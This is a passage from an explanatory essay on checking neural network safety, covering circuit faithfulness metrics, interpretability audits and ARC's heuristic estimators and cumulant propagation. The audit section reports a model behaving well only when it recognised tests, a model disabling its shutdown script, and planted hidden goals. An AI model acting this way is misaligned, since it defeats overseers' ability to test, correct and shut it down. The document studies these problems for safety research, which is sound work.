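A researcher who tests the circuit at x = 0.5 would accept it under the first two replacements and reject it under the other two. The output of 1.5 in the last row exceeds the limit of 1.2, but the network can't produce it for any x in [−1, 1], because no input makes both units active at once. An intervention can put a network into a state it never reaches in use, and the result is then little evidence of how the network normally operates.

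Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a more detailed hypothesis. The researcher states which inputs should be interchangeable for each part of the network, swaps in activations from those inputs and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. The correct explanation of the running example implies that all positive inputs are interchangeable for the second unit, and swapping among them changes nothing. The false explanation, that the second unit never matters, implies that all inputs are interchangeable for it. Swaps across the whole interval refute this, but swaps among positive inputs don't. Passing the test shows that none of the swaps tried contradicted the hypothesis. The full method treats every path from input to output separately. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) notes that this is often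 intractable because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Causal abstraction compares the network with a proposed algorithm. The researcher maps each variable in the algorithm to some of the network's activations, makes corresponding changes in both, and compares the outputs. A typical change replaces a variable's value with the one it takes on another input. The score is the share of such changes after which the outputs agree.

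In the running example, one candidate algorithm computes the positive part of x and the negative part of x separately and adds them. If x is 0.5 and the researcher copies the negative part from an input of −0.3, the algorithm returns 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and so does the network. Another candidate multiplies x by its sign. It also computes the absolute value, but copying the sign from a negative input makes it return −0.5. The network can't return a negative number, because it adds two hidden activations that are both at least 0. So the test can distinguish two algorithms that agree on every input. In practice, researchers test only a sample of the possible changes, so passing shows only that the algorithm and the network agree on those changes under that mapping.

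### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller and colleagues examined how much such choices matter in real models. Their main case was the most studied circuit in a language model, which Wang and colleagues (2023) found in GPT-2. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is Mary. The test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures the model's preference for Mary over John as a percentage of the intact model's preference. A faithful circuit should score about 100 percent.

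The original study reported 87 percent. It replaced the output of each component outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, and it treated positions in the sentence separately. When Miller and colleagues varied these choices, they got scores above 100 percent and below 0 percent for the same circuit. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores. With positions treated separately, which matches the original hypothesis most closely, the median was well above 100 percent.

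The score also depends on the order of calculation. The original study averaged the preferences over all prompts and then took the percentage, but taking a percentage for each prompt first and then averaging gives a substantially higher result. On some individual prompts the score reached tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100 percent can therefore hide large errors in both directions, which is a serious weakness if the explanation has to hold on a particular dangerous prompt.

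These discrepancies can arise because different ablations remove different information, and they need not mean that only one ablation is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what share of the preceding characters are the letter x. One connection carries information about position that is the same for every text. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be part of the circuit, whereas patching from another text leaves it intact, so the circuit can do without the connection. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had failed to recover the supposedly correct one, which earlier researchers had defined by zero ablation. All three succeeded once the definition used the same kind of ablation as the methods.

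The choice of ablation therefore helps determine what the circuit is supposed to explain. For the sentence about Mary, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include the mechanism that produces a name at all, while one tested with average values need only include the mechanism that picks the right name. Two scores are comparable only if the circuits are supposed to explain the same thing, yet Miller and colleagues found that seven earlier studies had used seven different procedures.

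### Many explanations can pass

More than one explanation can pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues trained a small network to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units, small enough that they could try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly and, for each circuit, an average of 536 consistent ways to read its units as logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms by causal abstraction, and both passed, with 159 perfect mappings to the network in total. Altogether, the network had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

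When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five in a larger set of experiments, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, which suggests that spare capacity allows more alternative explanations.

XOR is a weak test because a circuit has to get only four basic input combinations right. A language model has to satisfy far more constraints, but nobody can enumerate its circuits to see whether those constraints remove the ambiguity. The ambiguity remained in a slightly larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

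*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a similar conflict between two published studies of the same algorithmic task, which arrived at incompatible mechanisms that both seemed valid. The paper proposes choosing between explanations by criteria from the philosophy of science, including simplicity and success in predicting observations not used to build them. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in the XOR experiments. Prediction is more relevant to safety because two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree about an untested one, and running the network on that input can rule out at least one of them.

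An explanation doesn't have to be unique to help someone change a behaviour, as long as it reliably identifies an effective intervention. That isn't enough to argue that a dangerous mechanism is absent, because an explanation that passes every test may omit a component that matters on other inputs, as ReLU(x) does.

### Interpretation in audits of frontier models

The clearest practical successes have come from looking for specific problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes how interpretability helped audit Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

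Anthropic's researchers identified a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to roughly 8 percent, which is good evidence that the original 0 percent was misleading. The 8 percent doesn't estimate how often the released model misbehaves in use, because it was measured on an altered model with test prompts. The subtraction also only partly removed the effect of recognising a test, so even 0 percent after steering would not have shown that the model was safe.

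Auditors can practise on models whose problem is known to the organisers. The essay describes an exercise in which Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal through additional training and asked other researchers to uncover it. The DeepMind team lists extracting a hidden goal as one use of sparse autoencoders, which it considers powerful when researchers don't know in advance what to look for.

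Such exercises can measure how often an audit finds a problem that exists, but one success is far too few. If auditors find one planted goal in one attempt, the result is consistent at the 95 percent confidence level with a success rate as low as 5 percent. They would need 29 independent successes in a row to show with the same confidence that they find at least 90 percent of such goals. Even then, the result would apply only to planted goals of that kind, because a goal that arises in ordinary training may leave different traces.

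Auditors can confirm a problem they find by changing the suspected mechanism and observing the behaviour. But an audit can find nothing in an unsafe model because the dictionary lacks the relevant feature, the feature has a misleading label, or the computation runs through attention or through the part that the transcoder fails to reconstruct. None of the methods described so far quantifies the probability that a dangerous mechanism remains in that unexplained part.

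Interpretability also isn't always the best tool for an investigation. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The DeepMind team first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. Once the prompt clearly gave shutdown priority, the model always complied, so the team didn't need to examine its activations.

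### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Experiences like these have divided the field over what it should aim for. Researchers in ambitious interpretability try to reverse-engineer a network more or less completely, while those in pragmatic interpretability use whatever partial understanding helps with a specific safety problem. The DeepMind team, led by Nanda, had worked towards the first aim, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why it now pursues the second. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead.

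Part of the pragmatic case rests on the team's own record. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. In hindsight, the team argues, nobody knew how small the error needed to be, or what reducing it would make possible. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on sparse features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Results on making models forget information were similarly poor, and sparse autoencoders did not beat simple steering in the Sonnet 4.5 case. The team therefore recommends choosing a measurable task linked to a safety goal and trying the simplest methods first. It also thinks that very capable AI may arrive fairly soon, which favours work that produces useful results quickly.

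Critics reply that this standard favors the wrong work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have the extra burden of examining a model's internals but must compete with methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever performs best, whether or not it produces understanding. In the discussion of the DeepMind essay, one commenter argues that important scientific discoveries are nearly impossible to plan from their expected uses, and that Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world. Another participant answers that most progress comes from incremental work, which can reduce risk substantially.

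The DeepMind team concedes that full reverse-engineering might still succeed with more time and investment, and that some researchers should continue to pursue it. Its argument is about where additional effort will do the most good. Ameisen and colleagues, whose method comes closer to full reverse-engineering, expect better replacement models to make more of a model's behaviour understandable, either gradually or through a quite different way of dividing the model into parts.

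So far, the pragmatic approach has the better record of finding problems, since a partial tool needs to work only once to expose a misleading test result. It is much less useful for showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, because such a mechanism could be in the parts nobody has explained. Ambitious interpretability aims to explain those parts, but its best replacement for an 18-layer model differed from the original on half of the test prompts.

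## What is a heuristic argument, and how does it differ from a proof?

ARC sees the need to bound every interaction inside a network as the basic problem with provable guarantees. Each unanalysed interaction adds a worst-case error term, and the final bound gets looser as these terms accumulate. In ARC's example, a curve-detecting unit in an image classifier feeds a later curve-detecting unit. A proof of how the later unit responds would have to rule out a third unit that cancels the signal from the first. Interpretability researchers normally assume that no such unit exists until they find one.

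That assumption is often reasonable, but it is a claim that some structure is absent, and such claims are hard to prove. The digits of π are a standard example. If they behave like random digits, each of the ten digits makes up one tenth of the decimal expansion in the long run. Nobody has proved this, because a proof would have to rule out every pattern that could make one digit more common than the others. Estimating the share at 1/10 only requires that nobody knows of such a pattern.

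A heuristic argument starts from a default estimate of this kind and corrects it for whatever structure people have found.

### The presumption of independence

The default comes from a rule that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If someone has estimates for the probabilities of A and B but knows nothing about how the two are related, the best guess for the probability of both is P(A) × P(B). For numerical quantities X and Y, the corresponding guess is that the average of XY equals the average of X times the average of Y. The guess stands until someone points out a relation. The mathematician Terence Tao had set out the rule in almost the same form in 2012.

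Number theorists reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Among the numbers up to a large N, about one in ln N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, about one number in (ln N)² starts a twin pair, so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This count grows without limit as N increases, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes. Mathematicians have since found several ways in which the two events are related. For example, if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 percent. The conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes remains unproved.

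The same reasoning fails for pairs of primes that differ by 1. It again predicts infinitely many, with probability 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues use this case to distinguish two sources of uncertainty. One is chance, as when a short range of numbers happens to contain no twin primes. The other is that a new argument may overturn the estimate, and the stated probability does not include this possibility. So if a heuristic safety estimate puts a network's failure rate at one in a billion, that figure leaves out the chance that the argument behind it missed a connection between two parts of the network.

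### Heuristic estimators

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and checks whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator would do the same job for heuristic arguments. It takes a mathematical expression Y and an argument π, and returns an estimate of Y, written G(Y | π). Like a verifier, it processes only the arguments it is given and doesn't search for others. Unlike a verifier, which gives no verdict without a valid proof, it always returns a number, even with no arguments. It also has to combine several arguments, because no single one is final.

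*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Y, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no calculation, the best guess for each of the twenty digits is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for Y is 90. The first argument is a calculation showing that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, which changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The second shows that the next digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true value of Y, 78.

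The example also shows how a heuristic argument differs from sampling. The first four digits are 5, 4, 1 and 9, which add up to 19. A heuristic estimator uses these known values and keeps its guess of 4.5 for each of the other sixteen digits, for a total of 91. Someone who treated the four digits as a sample would multiply their average, 4.75, by 20 to get 95. The sampler uses the known digits as evidence about the unknown ones, so it matters how the sample was chosen, whereas the heuristic estimator uses each known digit only for its own contribution to the sum.

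Christiano and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning deductive and the second inductive, although they have no formal definition of the difference. They grant that sampling can be more convincing. If a program returns 1 on a thousand random inputs, it almost certainly returns 1 most of the time, and no overlooked relation can undermine that conclusion. But the sample doesn't show why. It would look the same if someone had scrambled the program to make it unreadable, while a deductive argument has to identify the part of the program that produces the result.

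Deduction also has a practical advantage over sampling when probabilities are very small. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. If its output bits behave like independent coin flips, a given input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs of 256 bits, so the chance that at least one of them produces all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent. Sampling would need roughly 2²⁵⁶ runs to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from a much smaller one, which is infeasible.

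### The running example

In the example network, y is the sum of two hidden activations, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with x uniform on [−1, 1]. Each activation is 0 half the time and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Its average is therefore 1/4, the average of its square is 1/6, and its variance is 1/6 − 1/16, or about 0.104.

Suppose the estimator has this information about each unit but none about how the units are related, so it treats them as independent. The averages add up to 0.5 and the variances to about 0.208. Neither unit can exceed 1, so y can exceed 1.2 only if both are active, which under independence has probability 1/4. When both are active, their values are two independent uniform numbers, which add up to more than 1.2 with probability 0.8²/2 = 0.32. The estimated probability that y exceeds 1.2 is therefore 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

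The true chance is zero. The missing argument is that the two units are never both active, because x and −x can't both be positive. Given this argument, the estimator can replace the assumed average product of the activations, 1/4 × 1/4, with the true value, 0. The covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together, is then −1/16. The variance of a sum includes twice the covariance, so the variance of y falls from 0.208 to 0.083. Because only one unit is active at a time, y never exceeds 1, and the estimated chance of exceeding 1.2 falls from 8 percent to 0.

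The correction left the mean at 0.5, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the parts are independent. A correct mean is therefore no evidence that the independence assumption holds. The first estimate matched the network's average output exactly, even though it was wrong about rare outputs.

Interval bound propagation ignores the same relation between the units, but its bound of y ≤ 2 is still true, whereas the heuristic estimate of 8 percent is false. Missing information makes a sound verifier's answer weaker, but it can make a heuristic estimate wrong, and a reader can't tell from the estimate alone which relations were left out.

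### Means and covariances, layer by layer

Christiano and colleagues describe two ways to apply the same reasoning step by step to a whole computation built from additions and multiplications. The simpler one, mean propagation, tracks only the average of each intermediate value. It adds the averages for a sum, which is exact, and multiplies them for a product, which relies on the presumption of independence. The result can be wrong even after a single step. If z has mean 0 and variance 1, mean propagation estimates the average of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true value is 1.

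Covariance propagation also tracks the variance of every value and the covariance of every pair. The average of a product is then the product of the averages plus the covariance, which gives the right answer for z × z. The method still needs an assumption to calculate the covariance between a product and a third value, because that depends on a three-way relation it doesn't track. It assumes that the three values follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve. This distribution has the highest entropy of any with the same means and covariances, meaning that it adds the least further structure.

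The affine steps in a neural network involve only sums and multiplication by constants, so means and covariances pass through them exactly. At an activation function, the method has to assume a shape for the distribution of the inputs. In the running example, covariance propagation can calculate from the weights 1 and −1 that the inputs to the two hidden units have a correlation of −1, so nobody has to supply the fact that the units are never both active. Mean propagation discards this correlation.

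An estimator can have the correct means and covariances and still be wrong about the probability of rare outputs. A Gaussian with the correct mean of 0.5 and the correct variance of 0.083 exceeds 1.2 with probability of about 0.8 percent. This is ten times closer than 8 percent to the true value, which is zero. To reach zero, the estimator must also use a fact about the shape of the distribution, that it stops at 1.

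Tracking every covariance takes a lot of computation, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of values. To reduce the work, the argument π can list the pairs to track, and the method sets every other covariance to zero. This shows concretely what a formal heuristic argument could look like, but it can produce impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. If the pair X and Z isn't on the list, the method estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative.

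X and Z are both closely related to Y, so a better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which changes the estimate to 0.42. For covariances, tracking every pair also avoids the problem. Cumulant propagation, which extends the method to relations among three or more values, has a similar problem, but Christiano and colleagues know of no remedy for it that avoids an exponential increase in computation.

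### Conditions for a reasonable estimator

Christiano and colleagues had no definition of a good estimator, but their 2022 paper proposes six properties that one should have. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates. The estimator should respect proofs, so a proof that Y is at least 0 should rule out a negative estimate for Y. Adding irrelevant arguments should not change an estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering arguments. When no argument relates two quantities, the estimate of their product should be the product of their estimates. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Cumulant propagation has five, but it does not respect proofs because it can give negative estimates for squares.

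The 2024 paper adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could, it should already have corrected them. Christiano and colleagues propose two formal versions, in which Π is a set of arguments and Π′, Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of that set. The first, iterated estimation, requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the sum of digits, the estimate after the first calculation is 90.5. The estimator's prediction of its estimate after the second calculation should then also be 90.5. A higher prediction would mean that the current estimate is too low.

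The second condition, error orthogonality, requires that

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is the estimate of another quantity X. If the estimate for the sum tended to be too low whenever the estimate for one of the digits was high, adding a multiple of the digit's estimate to the sum's estimate would improve it. The estimator would therefore not have made full use of its arguments.

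Both conditions are appealing, but they have done little to narrow the search for an estimator. An estimator might satisfy iterated estimation merely by detecting when Y is one of its own estimates and returning the required answer. Both conditions also concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, so they don't determine what it should return for any simple expression.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that avoids self-reference. It requires that, over a known distribution of problems, the estimator's errors average to zero and are uncorrelated with chosen predictors. They tested it on two problems and ran into difficulties on both. One was to estimate the average product of several Gaussian variables, which equals a sum with exponentially many terms. Two heuristic arguments might each add up a different selection of the terms, and the estimator has to combine the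 results. Combining them with the correct weights is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem, and 3-SAT is also used to show that exact verification is hard. An approximate combination is feasible if the two selections don't overlap too much, but the general case remains open.

The other problem was to estimate the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Linear regression on three simple predictors gave an estimator that met the new condition, but it sometimes gave a negative estimate for a matrix with only positive entries, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural estimator avoided this error but failed the condition. Christiano and colleagues concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed, and left open how to formalise the principle.

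### Objections and replies

Even with an ideal estimator, a true and relevant argument can make an estimate worse. For example, the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ is known to have no solution in positive whole numbers. In the 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues, a first heuristic argument gives a 2.8 percent chance of a solution. Ruling out one small case lowers this to 2.3 percent, and allowing for solutions that are multiples of smaller ones lowers it to 1.4 percent. Two further legitimate corrections raise it to 1.7 and then 2.2 percent.

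This becomes a serious problem when someone chooses which arguments to present. In the sum of twenty digits, nine are 5 or more. Presenting only those nine calculations would move the estimate from 90 to 109.5, and presenting only the other eleven would move it to 58.5. Every statement in both presentations would be true, but the correct sum is 78. A developer seeking approval for a model could likewise point out only the structure that lowers the model's estimated failure rate. A valid proof doesn't have this weakness, because it is conclusive no matter who supplies it or why.

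Christiano and colleagues accept that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them. They want an estimator whose estimate stays close to the right value once it has been given a good argument, whatever other arguments an adversary adds. This would protect against a misleading selection of arguments only if somebody had found and presented the good one. For now, I think the protection has to come from procedure, such as having someone other than the developer search for arguments, or fixing the search method before anyone sees the result.

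A second objection is that a heuristic estimate carries no guarantee for a particular network. Covariance propagation often gives more reasonable results than mean propagation on small random computations and shallow networks, but it is easy to construct cases where its estimate is worse than none. The 2022 paper describes a case that is especially relevant to rare failures. Fifteen balls start in the left half of a frictionless pool table, moving in random directions, and the task is to estimate the probability that most of them are in the left half 20 seconds later. Treating the balls as independent gives an answer extremely close to 50 percent, which is reasonable. But if all the balls happen to move almost parallel to the dividing line, they may never leave the left half or collide. Over long periods, this possibility accounts for most of the small remaining bias towards the left, and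 the independence assumption misses it completely. An estimate can therefore be right about typical behaviour but far off about the small probability of rare behaviour, such as a catastrophic failure.

ARC replies that confidence should come from a thorough search for structure. A proof may not exist, since proving the estimate for a large pool table would mean ruling out every kind of organised motion that could arise on it. Testers can also compare the heuristic estimate with the measured rate when failures are common enough to sample. ARC's matching sampling principle, a conjecture about how accurate such estimates can be for a given amount of computation, sets a standard of this kind. The comparison isn't possible for failures too rare to sample, where heuristic estimates would be most useful.

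Without an agreed formal definition, it is unclear whether heuristic arguments form a single kind of reasoning. Their record in number theory gives some reason to think they do. Euler conjectured in 1769 that no fourth power is the sum of three others. The heuristic argument predicts that such sums exist but are very rare, and a mathematician found one in 1988. The simple argument fails for a³ + b³ = c³, where it predicts a solution with probability 1 but there is none, because of a hidden relation between large and small solutions. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the unsolved problems in number theory listed on Wikipedia, but they caution that without a formal definition they can't rule out their own bias.

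One researcher who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial left convinced that the research programme rested on a confusion. To this researcher, proofs and statistical models seemed to be separate subjects, and examples such as twin primes seemed to belong to both only by accident. The researcher later withdrew part of this criticism because of the no-coincidence principle, the idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Suppose a program built from simple logical operations never returns a certain output, although a random function would almost certainly return it for some input. The reason may be logical, such as a final step that excludes the output, or statistical, such as most of the operations favouring other outputs. A full account of such coincidences would have to combine both kinds of reason, which is what ARC wants its formalism to do.

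The researcher changed their mind only partly. They still expect any fully general version to fail, because some true statements have no proof and because cryptography can hide the reason for a program's behaviour from anyone without the key. They think heuristic arguments are unlikely to expose deception that a model has hidden with cryptography, and that ARC would do better to study particular systems under specific assumptions than to look for a universal theory.

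## How accurate are heuristic estimates on neural networks?

In 2025, ARC narrowed its goal from a general theory to finding algorithms that estimate a network's average output by reasoning from its weights, and that are at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Such algorithms could also estimate failure rates, because if the last step of a network returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average output is the failure rate. Researchers can test an algorithm by comparing its estimate with the network's average output over billions of runs.

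### The matching sampling principle

A mechanistic estimate is a number deduced from a network's structure instead of inferred from sampled runs. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such an estimate can always be as accurate as sampling if the estimator receives suitable advice about the network.

Write M_θ(x) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. Averaging N runs takes N times as long as one run, and the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. Setting ε² = 1/N turns these two facts into a standard for an estimator G. In a first version of the principle, every network design has an estimator G, and all weights θ have an explanation π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε:

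- G takes at most a constant multiple of (time for one run)/ε²;
- the squared error of G is at most ε² × Var[M_θ(x)];
- G is mechanistic.

This version has a loophole, because π could simply state the average output and G could repeat it. ARC closes the loophole by adding a second input c, called the context, which changes the question. The same explanation now has to work for randomly chosen contexts:

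E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

In the running example, the context could be a threshold t, and the question could be how often y exceeds t. Identifying y as the absolute value of x answers this for every threshold. The frequency is 1 − t for t between 0 and 1, and zero above that. An explanation that only gives the answer for t = 1.2 is useless for other thresholds. A 100-bit context allows 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, too many for a short explanation to list the answers.

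The condition applies to the average context because accurate estimates may be infeasible for some contexts. If c can be any program that the network runs, an estimator that worked for every c would have to analyse arbitrary programs without advice about them.

The argument for the conjecture relies on the no-coincidence principle. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits for which a simple heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0.5, while the true average is 0.49. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. Over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, a gap this large can't be chance, so something about the circuit must explain it. Several parts of the circuit might reuse the same inputs, which π can describe. Or only the first ten bits might matter, with 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations giving 1. Then π can identify those bits, and G can check the combinations. If G only has time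 to check 512 of them, its error will be similar to that of sampling, which is why the conjecture is only that G can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they contain more structure, but this is a hope and not part of the conjecture.

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so a second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", adds an algorithm that produces π while the network trains. This algorithm has access to the same random choices as the training process and may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error condition then applies on average over training runs as well as contexts. If finding π took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

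Accurate heuristic estimates may require access to the training process. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing, in any feasible amount of time, beyond what it outputs. An analysis of finished weights could fail completely on a network scrambled this way. The argument π can include information recorded during training, but the estimator G doesn't have to verify that π is true, so an outsider who relies on the estimate also has to trust whoever recorded the training.

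Neither version is a precise mathematical statement, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, gives the working rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to parts of a network, so an estimator may not treat two units as correlated in general just because they were correlated in 100 runs. It may still choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it doesn't generalise from them to other cases. Without a definition, nobody can settle the general conjecture, but researchers can still compare a particular algorithm with sampling.

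### Cumulant propagation

The best-developed case is the work of Wu and colleagues on wide MLPs with random weights. Their networks have L hidden layers with n units each. The weights and inputs are independent Gaussians, with variance 2/n for the weights and 1 for the inputs. The algorithm uses the weights of a particular network to estimate its average outputs without running it.

The algorithm does this by tracking cumulants. The first-order cumulants of the activations are their means, and the second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. For three quantities with mean zero, the third-order cumulant is the average of their product. Higher-order cumulants measure relations among more quantities, beyond those the lower orders account for. In a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants from the third order up are zero, so a list of cumulants describes a distribution as a Gaussian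 plus a series of corrections. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and updates them layer by layer.

As in covariance propagation, the linear step, which multiplies the activations by a weight matrix W, is exact. Means μ become Wμ, covariances Σ become WΣWᵀ, and third-order cumulants follow the same pattern with three copies of W:

κ′(a, b, c) = Σ W_ai W_bj W_ck κ(i, j, k), summed over all i, j and k.

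This is simple but expensive. There are about n^K cumulants of order K, and updating them takes about n^(K+1) operations.

The activation step requires an approximation. The algorithm replaces the activation function with a sum of polynomials, called a Hermite expansion, that fits best where the unit's input is most likely to fall if it is Gaussian. For an input z with mean 0 and variance 1, the expansion of ReLU begins:

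ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

A general formula then gives the cumulants of the outputs in terms of those of the inputs. If two units have Gaussian inputs of this kind with correlation r, the covariance of their outputs is

0.25r + 0.080r² + 0.007r⁴ + …

In a wide random network, r is typically of order 1/√n for two different units, or about 1/16 at width 256. The second term is then about 2 percent of the first, so dropping it introduces little error.

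The running example fails this condition. Suppose x is Gaussian with variance 1 instead of uniform. The inputs to the two hidden units are x and −x, so they are perfectly negatively correlated (r = −1). The first term gives a covariance of −0.25, but the true value is about −0.16. The estimated mean of y, 0.80, is exact, but the estimated variance is 0.18, half the true value of 0.36. The method suits networks with many weakly correlated units.

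Even in a wide network, every unit has a correlation of 1 with itself. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate, more accurate method to calculate variances and higher cumulants that involve the same unit more than once. When the highest order K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one number that summarises part of the next order. When they removed both refinements, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

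The algorithm drops cumulants above order K, with the exception just mentioned. For a fixed depth, the mean squared error is then proportional to 1/n^K. Raising K by one therefore divides this error by about n, but it also multiplies the computing time by about n. When K is at least 3, a factorised version reduces the computing time by a factor of n without changing the estimate, because it stores the cumulants of order K in a compressed form with about n^(K−1) numbers. However, its computing time grows with the square of the depth instead of in proportion to it.

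### The theorems and the experiments

Wu and colleagues proved how the time needed for a mean squared error of order ε² grows with the width:

| Method | Time, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Sampling | n²/ε² |
| Basic cumulant propagation | n²/ε² |
| Factorised cumulant propagation | n/ε² |

The basic algorithm therefore matches sampling, and the factorised one beats it by a factor of n. The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend them. The result for the factorised version also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n², and for both algorithms ε must not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. The error is an average over random weights, so the theorems don't bound the error for any single network.

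The experiments used ReLU networks and took the average of 2³⁴ runs, about 17 billion, as the true answer. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, it was mostly 10 to 100 times smaller, and in some cases more than 100 times smaller. The algorithms remained more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, over budgets that spanned seven orders of magnitude. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of 10. Results were similar with two other activation functions.

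The factorised algorithm's advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error scales like (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly fit this. Raising K by one multiplies the computation by about n, and that much extra computation would divide sampling's squared error by about n. If the conjecture is right, it divides the algorithm's squared error by only about n/L, so the algorithm's squared error relative to sampling's grows by a factor of about L each time. A large enough width makes up for this, but the algorithm did badly on narrow, deep networks, and on some of them raising K made the estimate worse.

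The comparison also depends on counting operations instead of seconds. The count leaves out redundant calculations that the current code performs but an efficient program could avoid. In running time, the algorithms still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but generally by less. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to inefficient Python code, which seems plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated the full advantage in running time.

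### Rare events and training

To create rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They ran the factorised algorithm with K = 3, which took about as much compute as 5,700 sampled runs. Its relative error was below 30 percent for probabilities around one in 570,000, which are a hundred times too small to detect with that many samples. It beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million. For smaller probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

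One alternative measured the mean and variance of the threshold's input by sampling and assumed the input was Gaussian. Adding a sampled third-order cumulant improved the estimate, and calculating that cumulant from the weights improved it more. This fits the running example, where the correct mean and variance were not enough to get the probability of a rare output right.

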